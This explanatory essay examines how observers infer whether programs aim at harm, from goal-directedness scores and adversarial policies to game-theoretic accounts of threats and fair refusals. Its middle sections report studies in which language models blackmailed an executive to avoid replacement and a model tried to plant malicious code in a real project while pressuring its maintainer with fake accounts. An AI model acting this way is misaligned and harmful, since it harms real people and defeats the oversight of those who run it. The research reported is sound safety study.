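Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the value of source code with a poker game. Alice holds a full house, and only four tens would beat her, but Bob is betting as if he had them. She calls, matching his bet so that they compare hands. She may want Bob's money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Alternatively, she might be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by losing, and have worked out from his manner that he has the tens. These two explanations give her exactly opposite reward functions on this hand.

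Alice might be using either of two algorithms. The first estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The second estimates that chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Someone who could read the algorithm would know which one she was using. Watching more hands would also help, since only the second would have her fold a strong hand because Bob looked nervous.

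The reader must still interpret the variables correctly. A programmer could rename the planner's "loss of support" as "public benefit" without changing any headlines. To find out what the number measures, the reader would have to check how the program calculates it and whether it changes with the mayor's standing in the polls.

In a very simple program, the friend and the enemy may differ only in notation. The planner's main line could be "pick the outlet that leaves the most loss" or "pick the outlet that leaves the least support", and nobody would call the second version a friend of the mayor. A real hopeless friend would need another part that could conflict with its behaviour, such as a routine that detects the mayor's losses and tries to reverse them.

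### What Rice's theorem forbids

Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can always determine correctly whether an arbitrary program has a given property, if the property concerns what programs do and some programs have it while others don't. This result is known as Rice's theorem.

The proof relies on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will ever stop, which Alan Turing had shown no algorithm can solve for every program. Suppose we had a checker that could always tell whether a program publishes the mayor's file. To find out whether an unrelated program X ever stops, we could write a program that runs X and then publishes the file. This program publishes the file if and only if X stops, so the checker would solve the halting problem.

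Rice's theorem rules out a universal detector of harmful behaviour, but people can still examine particular programs. Anybody can see what the boss's two-row script will do. A checker can handle many programs correctly if it may answer "unknown" for the rest. An inspector can go through a table of 1,048,576 rows one by one, because the program always finishes and has a limited number of inputs. The table with 10^90 rows is too large to check this way, a practical limit that is separate from Rice's theorem.

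The theorem also concerns what programs compute, not how they compute it. It therefore doesn't cover Filan's question of whether the code contains an optimisation algorithm, though that question may be hard for other reasons. And a programmer who wants others to trust a program can write it in a form they can check.

### Identical code, opposed interests

A reader who understands every line of a program may still not know its aim if the code refers to the machine it runs on. Suppose two rival bosses install identical copies of a program that tries to increase "the money in my owner's account". One copy tries to enrich the first boss, and the other tries to enrich the second.

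The two copies rank outcomes differently, so they have different utility functions despite having the same source code. If they compete for the same $100 and the first boss gets *x*, one copy's utility is *x* and the other's is 100 − *x*. To know which outcomes a copy prefers, an observer must also know whose account "my" refers to. Two identical learning programs that each seek their own reward signal also have different utility functions.

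The copies' interests are now exactly opposed, but neither needs to aim at the other's loss. Each would take the money just as readily if the rival boss were glad to lose it.

### Scoring the mouse

An observer can choose a goal and measure how well it predicts a system's behaviour, without asking which goal the system really has. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines a score for this called maximum entropy goal-directedness. Entropy measures randomness, and the method assumes as little as possible about how an agent pursues its goal.

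Their example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor. It can see whether the cheese is on its left or its right, each of which is equally likely, and it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The observer's proposed utility function gives 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The calculation has four steps:

1. For every level of success that is possible, the observer finds the most random policy that achieves it. In this case, such a policy goes towards the cheese with probability *e*^β / (*e*^β + *e*^−β), where β represents how strongly the utility function influences the choice.
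2. The observer picks the β that best predicts the mouse. This is the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69, which gives a probability of exactly 0.8.
3. The average logarithm of the probability that this policy gives to the mouse's actual choices is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50.
4. Guessing at random between two directions would give ln 0.5, or −0.69. The score is the improvement over guessing, −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19.

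A mouse that always goes to the cheese is perfectly predictable, so its score is 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69. A mouse that chooses at random scores 0. But β can also be negative, and this has an odd result for mice that avoid the cheese:

| How often the mouse goes to the cheese | Score | Signed score |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.19 | −0.19 |
| 0% | 0.69 | −0.69 |

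The ordinary score is as high for a policy that minimises a utility function as for one that maximises it. MacDermott and colleagues argue that this is right because the score measures how unlikely a result is to be accidental, and a mouse that never reaches the cheese is unlikely to be missing it by chance. They also suggest the signed variant for anyone who would rather call such a mouse negatively goal-directed. It multiplies the score by −1 if the policy's expected utility is lower than a random policy's.

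MacDermott and colleagues prove that multiplying the utility function by any nonzero number, including −1, leaves the ordinary score unchanged, so that score cannot distinguish an agent that is good at minimising a utility function from one that is bad at maximising it. The signed score can distinguish *R* from −*R* because it adds the kind of assumption Armstrong and Mindermann asked for, that agents do better than chance at what they are trying to do.

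With the sign added, the score measures how far a program's behaviour looks like minimising someone else's utility. The boss's planner always picks the worst of four outlets for the mayor, so its signed score for the mayor's utility is −ln 4, or −1.39, for each night, the lowest possible with four options. But a low score does not prove that a program aims to minimise that utility. A chess program that plays perfectly gets a very low score for its opponent's utility simply because the opponent wants to win.

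The two explanations can be told apart when the goals favour different choices. Suppose the builder of interstellar highways takes the faster of two routes past each of four planets. The inhabitants of two planets dislike that route, and those of the other two like it equally strongly. The builder's score for speed is 0.69 per planet. Its score for the inhabitants' utility is 0, because it does what they want half the time. If the inhabitants of all four planets had disliked the route, the utility score would have been −0.69, and the builder would have looked like an enemy.

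The score therefore depends on which situations and goals the observer includes. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that any such measure shows only how well a formal model fits a system. They ask, for instance, how an observer would tell a mouse that wants one particular piece of cheese from a mouse that would accept any cheese.

### Opponents trained to make a victim lose

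Researchers have trained programs by rewarding them for another program's failure. In *Adversarial Policies* (2020), Gleave and colleagues took programs that already controlled simulated robots in two-player zero-sum games, stopped their training, and then trained new opponents against them.

In one game, the victim has to run past an opponent and cross a line. An ordinary opponent won 47 per cent of games, while a specially trained one won 86 per cent. The trained opponent never stood up, but moved on the ground in ways that disrupted the victim's control of its body. The victim did much better when the researchers hid the opponent's position from it, which confirms that the opponent had been winning by affecting what the victim saw.

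The training objective here made the victim's loss an end in the sense that it served no further goal. But an objective of winning would have produced the same opponent, as in any zero-sum game. The finished opponent also contains no explicit record of the victim's utility, so reversing the victim's preferences after training would not change it, whereas reversing them before training would have produced an opponent that helped the victim cross the line. If the harm has a purpose, it lies in the training and in the researchers who set the reward, as with the model-free learners that Ashton and Franklin discussed.

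### Not trying, or not knowing

Most programs that people worry about today are language models, which developers train on large amounts of text and then on many kinds of task. The developers did not write one reward function that explains everything a model does. A model may also fail at a task because it lacks the ability, which makes its aims harder to infer.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate trying from succeeding. They define goal-directedness as the share of a model's relevant capability that it actually uses:

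(actual result − random result) / (best result possible with the model's capabilities − random result).

Suppose random stacking produces a tower 15 cm high on average, and a model using its full skill would reach 18 cm. A model that builds to 17 cm scores two-thirds, and one that builds to 14 cm scores minus one-third. Everitt and colleagues call a negative score "anti-goal-directedness".

Everitt and colleagues gave eight models from three companies tasks involving toy blocks. With three to five blocks available, the models had to build either the tallest tower they could from two blocks or two towers as equal in height as possible. In some tasks they first had to measure the blocks with an unreliable ruler, which they could use as often as they liked. The researchers estimated each model's capabilities by testing it separately on the parts of the task. They ran each task 30 times for each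 number of blocks.

Most models did not make full use of their abilities. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and carried on building. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped a little, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it do worse.

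These models are old by now, and nobody was harmed, so the results are not evidence of harm as an end or as a means. Neglect of this kind could hurt someone who depended on the result, but only through indifference. Somebody who suspected a program of working against a client could measure what the program can do and use the formula to compare this with what the client gets. Laziness alone should produce a score between 0 and 1, while reliable sabotage should push it below 0. Everitt and colleagues point out that their method covers only the goal in the prompt, so a low score might also mean that a model was pursuing some other goal, such as finishing quickly.

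A program may also do the wrong thing because it is mistaken about its surroundings. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, to find its way to a goal square through mazes it could see in full. To find out what the model took its surroundings to be, they trained a small separate network to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity. Overall, the reconstruction identified about 70 per cent of the squares correctly. It usually placed the model and the goal in roughly the right area but was less reliable about walls.

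On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right in the maze shown by the decoded map. If a program of this kind knocked somebody over, it would matter in judging its aim whether its map had a person in that square, since the program could resemble the man who ran over his uncle without recognising him.

Another experiment by Arghal and colleagues concerns means and ends. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key every time. They then removed the door but left the key, which was now useless. The model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal, it took the one with the key in 67.3 per cent of runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games.

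This is a reason for caution about tests that remove a motive and look for a change in behaviour. The key was only a means to the goal, but part of the behaviour continued after it stopped being useful. Likewise, a program that kept harming people after the harm stopped being useful could be acting from a habit left over from training rather than from spite. The maps also need careful interpretation, because a map that an observer can decode is not necessarily the one that the model uses. Arghal and colleagues could read information from single layers of the network, but altering the activity of single layers did not reliably change the model's moves.

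### Taking away the motive for blackmail

The best-known experiments on harmful conduct by language models are about blackmail. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere put 16 models in charge of a fictional company's email. The emails showed that an executive was about to replace the model and was having an affair. In the main version, the company's plans also conflicted with the goal the researchers had given the model. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed the executive in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent.

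The researchers also ran versions without one or both of the motives. Either the replacement or the conflict of goals was enough on its own to produce blackmail in some models. With neither, blackmail almost disappeared. A model that wanted to hurt the executive for its own sake would still have had the same reason and opportunity, because it could still exploit the affair and the executive would still have minded exposure. This suggests that the models used the prospect of harm as a means of keeping their position or protecting their goal.

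The version without motives had a few exceptions, in which two Gemini models reasoned that blackmail would stop the affair from damaging the company and mistook preventing that damage for part of their job. Behaviour that persists after an experimenter removes the obvious motive may therefore have another motive that the experimenter overlooked.

Blackmail depends on the victim's dislikes much more clearly than the attacks on other programs did. The threat would be worthless against an executive who wanted the affair to become public. A model that knew the executive wanted this and still sent the message would not have been trying to make the executive worse off. However, the experiments measured whether models made the threat, and a model that intended to keep the secret even if the threat failed could have written the same message.

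As in the GPT-4 demonstrations, rewriting the prompt changes more than one thing, which weakens the test. An email about replacement gives the model a motive, but it may also make the scenario resemble a thriller in which the machine fights back. Claude Opus 4's behaviour did depend on how it interpreted the scenario. When the researchers asked it to consider whether it was in a test, it blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and 6.5 per cent of those where it concluded that it was not.

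Gomez's *Adapting Insider Risk Mitigations for Agentic Misalignment* (2025) kept the motive for blackmail but gave the models another way to act on it. Across ten models and 66,600 runs of the same scenario, the average blackmail rate fell from 38.73 per cent to 1.21 per cent when a model could report its concerns through a channel that guaranteed a pause and an independent review. This is again consistent with harm being a means, since an agent that values the harm itself has no reason to prefer a harmless substitute. The channel may have worked partly by reminding the models that the company had rules.

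### The attack on a software project

In the blackmail scenarios, everyone the models could have hurt was fictional. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, found that models in one of its tests had acted against real people. The test was a hacking exercise in which a model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. UK AISI ran it 122 times with several models, and in ten runs a model took unauthorised action on the live internet. Nine of those ten were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the testers had deliberately enabled internet access and disabled the safeguards Anthropic puts on its general-release models.

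In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm. The model described the maintainer as a simulated character, so an obvious explanation was that it did not know it was attacking a real person.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the run from just before the attack. Long runs like this one rely on summaries of the model's earlier work. The researchers added up to 16 statements to the summary, each indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise or that the model was on the real internet. A simulator with no internet access supplied the results of the model's actions. The researchers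 ran 25 replays at each of nine levels of clarification and counted both attempts and preparations as continuing the attack.

The clarifications did not change how often Mythos 5 attacked, and it continued in every replay even with all 16 in place. Yet when the researchers stopped and asked it, about four clarifications were enough for it to answer, more often than not, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the exercise. Adding a section that told it not to attack reduced the attacks to 3 of 25 replays. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of Anthropic's own replays from one point in the run, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models.

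Mythos 5 used the maintainer as a means, because it needed them to accept the code, but it gained nothing from their *loss*. A maintainer who enjoyed being tricked would have served just as well, as a willing victim would have for the gangster who wanted to silence a witness. The harm looks like a side effect to which the model gave too little weight, or none. Järviniemi and colleagues likewise think the model's reasoning was probably biased towards completing its task, though they say this is difficult to establish.

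The attack rate alone could not have ruled out spite, because it was already so high that a model that wanted real victims could not have attacked more often. The model's reasoning is better evidence. Mythos 5 kept arguing that the maintainer was simulated, and a spiteful agent would have no wish to believe that its victim did not exist.

Many of these arguments were bad. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid argument across the models they tested, and every one supported the conclusion that the maintainer was not real. This is evidence against complete indifference, since a system that gave no weight to harm or to the rules would not have needed an excuse. Mythos 5 may have given some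 weight to harm or to the rules, but too little to make it abandon the attack.

The researchers then wrote 100 simulated hacking exercises to find out how common this behaviour is, and ran each one two to five times per model. The table shows the share of runs in which a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main reason in its reasoning when it did not.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not going ahead |
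|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same rate, but Claude Opus 5.5 mostly stopped because the attack would have been wrong or forbidden, while GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it expected the attack to be impractical. Stopping for that reason doesn't show concern for the target, so GPT-5.5 might do more harm in a situation where attacking was easier.

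The lower rates for Anthropic's newer models are also hard to interpret. These models considered that they might be in a test of their alignment, meaning whether they act as their developers intend, much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2 per cent of runs. They may have behaved well because they suspected a test. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 per cent of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so it may have carried out attacks without believing that there was anyone to harm.

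## When is harm done on purpose a threat, and when a fair refusal?

An agent can intend to make another worse off without making a threat. The mayor who refuses to pay a blackmailer wants blackmail to be unprofitable, and a person who turns down an insulting offer wants the other party to regret making it. Game theorists and philosophers have proposed several further conditions for a threat. These conditions classify most everyday cases the same way, but refusals are harder to classify.

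### Harm that the threatener would rather not do

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) defined a threat as a declaration that the speaker will do something, depending on what the other party does, even though the speaker would plainly prefer not to do it when the time came. Schelling preferred to call the statement a warning if the speaker would want to carry it out. A householder who says they will call the police on a trespasser is giving a warning, but one who says they will shoot is making a threat. A warning can benefit both sides by helping them avoid a result neither wants.

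Under a similar definition, common in textbooks, Alice threatens Bob if she says she will respond to some act of his in a way that harms them both. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa had also required the harm to be worse for the target than for the threatener, but Schelling disagreed. In one of his games, the target prefers an option worth 2 to the target and 1 to the threatener. The threatener vows to leave both with 0 unless the target takes a different option, worth 1 to the target. A target who believes this will choose 1 over 0, however much the threatener would lose by carrying out the threat. Only the order of each player's own payoffs matters, so the lack of a common unit for their utilities is not a problem.

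*The Blackmail Equation* describes a model of blackmail that Armstrong credits to Yudkowsky. A baron and a countess have had an affair, and exposure would leave each of them 100 worse off. The countess can pay the baron 10 for his silence. The baron has four possible policies, and the table assumes that the countess believes whichever he adopts.

| Baron's policy | Countess's best reply | Baron gets | Countess gets |
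|---|---|---|---|
| Never reveal the affair | Don't pay | 0 | 0 |
| Always reveal it | Don't pay | −100 | −100 |
| Reveal it only if she pays | Don't pay | 0 | 0 |
| Reveal it only if she doesn't pay | Pay | 10 | −10 |

The last policy is the best for the baron, although he would much rather stay silent if the countess refused, so it is a threat under both definitions. Armstrong jokes that the baron could also promise to burn down his own palace, since he never has to carry out the threat if she pays. The model assumes that the countess treats the baron's policy as fixed, while he does not treat hers that way. The refusing mayor rejects this assumption.

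Schiller, in *Is that a threat?*, distinguishes threats from warnings differently. A threat is an attempt to change the game being played, whereas a warning informs someone about the game they are already in. Suppose Biggs is about to take the last slice of pizza, and Wedge says she will punch him if he does. Wedge is making a threat because she is adding a punch to an ordinary choice about pizza. If a bystander, Luke, tells Biggs that Wedge will punch him, Luke is giving a warning, since he has no control over what she does.

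The two accounts disagree about sadists. If Wedge would enjoy punching Biggs, then she would not prefer to hold back, so on Schelling's definition her statement is a warning rather than a threat. Schiller treats her enjoyment as making the threat credible.

### Robbers, landlords, buyers and prisons

Forum discussions of *planecrash* suggest another criterion, under which an act is part of a threat if it makes sense only because the agent expects the target to respond. This can be compared with Schelling's definition and with the idea of purposeful harm, here judged by the preference-reversal test from the discussion of aiming at another's loss:

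| Case | Carrying it out costs the speaker | It makes sense only if the target responds | It depends on the target minding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baron who will expose the affair unless paid | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Robber who fears that a gunshot will bring the police | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Robber who is safer with the victim dead | No | No | No |
| Robber who would enjoy shooting the victim | No | No | Yes |
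| Landlord who can let the flat to someone else | No | No | No |
| Landlord who would be left with an empty flat | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Buyer who has found a cheaper supplier | No | No | No |
| Buyer who has nowhere else to go | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Prison to keep a burglar out of people's houses | No | No | No |
| Prison only to deter burglary | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The columns differ only for the robber who enjoys shooting people. In ordinary language, all of these robbers are threats. But if the robber is safer with the victim dead, the victim has no reason to hand over any money unless the robber can also promise not to shoot afterwards.

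The landlord and buyer examples show that these criteria do not depend on anyone's rights. "Pay the rent or leave" is a warning when other tenants are waiting and a threat when the flat would stay empty, even though the lease is the same. A tenant who ignored every threat in this sense would have to know whether the landlord could find someone else. Likewise, a buyer who says "cut your prices by 5 per cent or we'll stop buying" may be giving the seller useful information or may be hoping never to have to follow through.

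Punishment is more complicated because a state may jail one burglar to deter others. The state then wants to carry out the sentence, so Schelling's definition would make announcing the punishment a warning, yet punishing for this reason would be pointless if nobody responded to it. Schiller mentions that a reputation for carrying out punishments can also make a threat credible.

Many people consider punishment legitimate even when it is clearly a threat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coercion explains that people have justified state coercion by its role in preventing private violence and making cooperation possible. In Armstrong's story, the countess's brother, an archduke, could similarly deter the baron by vowing to shoot him if he tries to blackmail her. Carrying out the vow would leave the archduke worse off, and making it only makes sense if the baron responds to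 it. By every definition so far, the vow is a threat, just as the baron's blackmail is.

### Threats that would collapse if tested

*Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols* (Gradwohl, Livne and Rosen, 2010) formally defines an *empty* threat, one that a rational threatener would not carry out. The definition starts from a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies where no player would gain by changing only their own. In one such equilibrium, the countess pays, and the baron's strategy is to reveal the affair if she doesn't. Given his strategy, she gets −10 by paying and would get −100 by refusing.

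To find out whether the countess faces an empty threat, we suppose that she refuses and then let the baron respond rationally. He keeps quiet, because silence gives him 0 and exposure −100. The countess also gets 0, which is better than −10, so the threat was empty. More generally, a player faces a threat at some point in the game if

expected utility of another action, followed by threat-free play > expected utility of the planned action, followed by threat-free play.

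"Threat-free play" means that nobody faces an empty threat later on. The definition therefore refers to itself, but in a finite game one can apply it by starting with the last move and working backwards. A *threat-free* Nash equilibrium is one in which no player faces an empty threat at any point.

Game theorists already had a stricter requirement, subgame perfection, under which every player must respond in the best way at every point, even points the game never reaches. Gradwohl and colleagues wanted a weaker one for cryptography, where the best response might involve breaking a code that no practical computer could break. Their definition permits a poor response if a better one would only hurt the other player, who then has no reason to make the move that calls for a response.

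The definition handles the baron's case well, but it also makes the mayor's policy of refusal an empty threat against the boss. In the payoff table for the mayor's game, the boss gets 0 by leaving alone a mayor who always refuses. If the boss blackmailed the mayor and the mayor then chose the best reply, the mayor would pay and the boss would get 20. The definition covers declarations that a person would abandon when the time came, and a commitment to refuse blackmail is one of these.

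The preference-reversal test gives a similar result. Suppose the boss's preferences were reversed, so that a payment was worth −20 to the boss and a refusal 1. The mayor would then do best to pay every blackmailer, because this would keep blackmailers away. So the mayor's actual policy of refusing depends on the boss wanting the money. By the test, the mayor is using the boss's loss as a means of preventing blackmail, if "loss" means getting less than the boss would have got from a mayor who pays.

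### Turning down five chips out of twelve

The ultimatum game, in which a responder can accept a proposed split or leave both players with nothing, has the same difficulty in a purer form. Say the proposer offers to split twelve chips 7:5, keeping seven. By rejecting, the responder gives up five chips and the proposer loses seven. Rejecting makes sense only because proposers who expect it will offer more, and it would not influence a proposer who didn't mind losing the chips. Schelling's definition, the textbook definition, the forum criterion and purposeful harm all imply that a declared policy of rejecting such offers is a threat. It is also an empty threat in Gradwohl and colleagues' sense, because once the offer is made, the responder does better by taking the five chips.

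Yudkowsky does not regard it as a threat. In *planecrash*, children in dath ilan learn to play the game by splitting twelve sweets, and the recommended responder does not simply reject every unequal offer. If 6:6 is fair and the proposer offers 7:5, the responder accepts with a probability just under 6/7. The proposer then expects 7 × 6/7, or 6, less a tiny amount, and so would have done slightly better by offering 6:6. For greedier offers, the responder calculates the probability in the same way but subtracts a little more:

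| Offer | Responder accepts with probability just under | Proposer expects just under | Responder expects about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7:5 | 86% | 6 | 4.3 |
| 8:4 | 75% | 6 | 3.0 |
| 9:3 | 67% | 6 | 2.0 |
| 10:2 | 60% | 6 | 1.2 |
| 11:1 | 55% | 6 | 0.5 |

A responder who rejected all these offers would also give proposers a reason to be fair, but would get nothing from anyone who offered less by mistake or had a different idea of fairness. The table gives the highest acceptance probabilities that don't make an unfair offer profitable. Another simple rule would be to accept with a probability equal to the responder's share of the chips. This would also make 6:6 the proposer's best offer, but the responder would reject half of the fair offers and more than half of the 7:5 ones.

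A proposer can exploit this method by making a second offer. Suppose someone offers 11:1 and, if the responder rejects it, offers 6:6. The proposer expects about 6 from the first offer. The responder rejects that offer with probability of about 5/11, so the second adds 6 × 5/11, or 2.7, for a total of 8.7. The responder can prevent this by refusing to make any deal after rejecting an unfair offer. But that would also rule out a deal with someone who had made an honest mistake about what the chips were worth, and the responder may be unable to tell them from someone testing the rule.

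### Where the six comes from

Probabilistic rejection reduces the losses from conflict, but the responder's policy still fits the definitions. The responder destroys twelve chips about one time in seven when offered a 7:5 split, and does so because proposers mind the loss. Yudkowsky's reason for not calling this a threat must be that the proposer can always get a fair share by making a fair offer.

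The calculation itself has no way of identifying a fair share. Let *g* be what the other party gets if you agree, *r* what they get if you refuse, and *d* what you regard as their due. You should agree with a probability just under

(*d* − *r*) / (*g* − *r*).

This formula covers blackmail as well as bargaining:

| Situation | *g* | *r* | *d* | Agree with probability just under |
|---|---|---|---|---|
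| Responder offered 7:5, who thinks 6:6 is fair | 7 | 0 | 6 | 86% |
| Mayor who thinks the boss is due nothing | 20 | −1 | 0 | 5% |
| Mayor who thinks the boss is due 10 for an old debt | 20 | −1 | 10 | 52% |
| Responder offered 6:6, who wants nine of the twelve chips | 6 | 0 | 3 | 50% |

The 5 per cent is 1/21, the same limit at which blackmailing the mayor stops being worthwhile. The mayor who ignores blackmail, the responder who usually accepts 7:5, and the greedy responder in the last row, who destroys the chips half the time when offered an equal split, are thus all following the same rule with different values of *d*. If rejecting 7:5 is a fair refusal and rejecting 6:6 is extortion, the only difference is the value of *d*, which comes from the responder rather than from the game.

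Rescaling the other party's utility does not affect the result, because it changes *g*, *r* and *d* together. The lack of a common unit matters earlier, when the responder chooses *d*, because giving each party six chips may not give them equal utility.

One proposed definition of a threat is an attempt to get more than the threatener could if everyone were rational and coordinated, with others getting less as a result. By this definition, a responder who insists on 6:6 is not making a threat if rational players would coordinate on 6:6. The definition still relies on a standard of fairness, since 7:5 and 11:1 also divide all the chips and leave both players better off than no deal.

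### Threats, offers and baselines

Philosophers who write about coercion face the same problem. They usually say that a threat would make someone worse off than some baseline if they didn't comply, while an offer would make them better off than that baseline if they accepted. They disagree about what the baseline is.

In a 1969 essay, Robert Nozick distinguished threats from offers by first comparing a proposal with the normal and expected course of events. He then considered a slave owner who beats his slave every day and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with an ordinary day, but a threat compared with how people ought to treat each other, because the owner should not be beating the slave or owning him. Nozick held that when the two baselines conflict, we should use the one the recipient prefers. The slave would rather not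 be beaten at all, so the proposal is a threat.

This rule works less well for bargaining. Suppose responders in some town have always accepted a single chip, and one of them starts rejecting 11:1 splits. Proposers are now worse off than they expected, and they would prefer to keep the old custom as their baseline, so under this rule the new policy would be a threat. *Coercion* (2026), a university handout, reports a similar objection by Harry Frankfurt, that a merchant who raises his prices makes his customers worse off than before but is only making a poorer offer.

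Frankfurt proposed a "subtraction" baseline instead, which is roughly what would happen without the other party's contribution. The merchant's high prices are an offer, because his customers couldn't get his goods without him. Blackmail is a threat, because the mayor's secrets would be safe if there were no blackmailer.

The subtraction baseline handles the ultimatum game surprisingly well. Without a responder, the proposer would get no chips, so a responder who rejects 7:5 is only declining to help, whatever one's view of fairness. The baseline separates refusals from threats, but it doesn't separate fair refusals from greedy ones. A responder who holds out for nine chips is also only declining to help, like a merchant who charges high prices.

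Payoffs alone are not enough to tell a threat from a fair refusal. For example, a merchant carrying twelve bales of silk might meet a highwayman on the road. The merchant proposes a split, and the highwayman either accepts it or burns all the silk. The payoffs are the same as in the ultimatum game, but without the highwayman the merchant would still have twelve bales. A merchant who thought equal splits were always fair would have one and a half bales left after three such meetings.

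*Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"*, a forum post, makes this point about decision theory in general. It says people compare a proposal with a "default" in which the other party does nothing, and that both of the target's options are worse than the default in blackmail and better in trade. Once the target has received the proposal, however, the default is no longer possible and can't be worked out from the remaining payoffs. The post concludes that advice such as "don't respond to blackmail" relies mostly on intuition, because people must use intuition to classify a situation as blackmail before the advice applies.

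Armstrong tested such intuitions with further stories about the baron and the countess. The countess owns a left winged sandal, which is nearly worthless without the right one. The baron has no use for sandals, but he sets out to buy the right one before she can, so that he can sell it to her at a high price. His purchase costs him money, makes sense only if she responds, and leaves her worse off than if he had done nothing. Yet most people would call it speculation, not blackmail. Later, having spent 19.98 silver pieces, he commits to accepting nothing below 20, although he would still profit at 19.99. Any seller with a fixed minimum price does something similar.

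### When doing nothing is the wrong default

In a comment on *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"*, a reader imagines demanding $1,000 to pull a drowning child out of a pond. By the subtraction baseline this is an offer, because the child would drown if the rescuer were not there. It seemed like blackmail to the reader, and another commenter explained that the default here is saving the child, because that is what a person should do. On this view, the baseline is what fairness or morality requires. That would explain why rejecting 7:5 is a refusal and rejecting 6:6 is extortion, and why the archduke may threaten the baron but not the other way round. It also fits a scene in *planecrash* in which the owner of a stolen shirt would be willing to spend more than the shirt is worth to catch the thief.

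Other commenters tried to avoid relying on moral standards. One suggested comparing the proposal with what the other party would do if they thought you could not respond to incentives. By this test, someone who would have saved the child for nothing is blackmailing you if they ask for money, while someone who would have walked past is offering a trade, so the more callous person looks better. Another commenter replied that an agent incapable of responding to incentives is not well defined, since it might respond to anything else instead.

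Another suggestion was that you want a trader to pick you but a threatener to pick someone else. The mayor would be glad if the boss chose another victim, and the merchant would be glad to miss the highwayman. A proposer, however, would rather meet a responder who insists on 6:6 than meet nobody. The test is easy to apply, but burglars would also like the police to pick someone else, so it identifies threats without showing which are legitimate.

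Another example from that thread shows that an offer can include deliberate harm. Nineteenth-century train companies fitted third-class carriages with uncomfortable benches so that people would buy second-class tickets. This worked only because passengers disliked hard benches. If they had loved them, the companies would have done better to fit soft ones. The companies were therefore aiming to make third-class passengers worse off, yet a passenger who could not afford second class might still have preferred a hard bench to walking.

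A moral baseline has its own problem, because it can make objections to threats circular. In *Coercive Wage Offers*, David Zimmerman discusses whether employers coerce workers who have no good alternative. He points out that people object to coercion because it undermines freedom. If we must decide what employers owe their workers before we can call a wage offer coercive, we cannot use the coercion to show that the employers are doing wrong. Similarly, someone who defines threats as unfair demands cannot then argue that a demand is unfair because it is a threat.

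According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Alan Wertheimer thought that several baselines may be useful at once, and that the right one depends on what is at issue. This is reasonable for a judge, who can explain the choice to both sides. It is harder for an agent with a policy of ignoring threats, because the policy deters people only if they can predict which baseline the agent will use.

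### When the parties disagree about fairness

Even in a game with twelve chips, reasonable people can disagree about what is fair. Suppose two children earn the chips by solving a puzzle together, and the work costs Ann the equivalent of three chips and Ben the equivalent of one. There are at least three ways to divide the chips:

| Standard | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 6 | 6 |
| Shares in proportion to effort | 9 | 3 |
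| Equal gains after subtracting effort | 7 | 5 |

The last of these gives each child enough chips to make up for the work, then splits the remaining eight equally. This is the Shapley value, a standard solution in cooperative game theory. In *planecrash*, the children of dath ilan divide the chips in proportion to how hard each player says they worked, which relies on everyone being honest. People in Golarion, another of the story's worlds, ignore the difference in effort and take equal shares.

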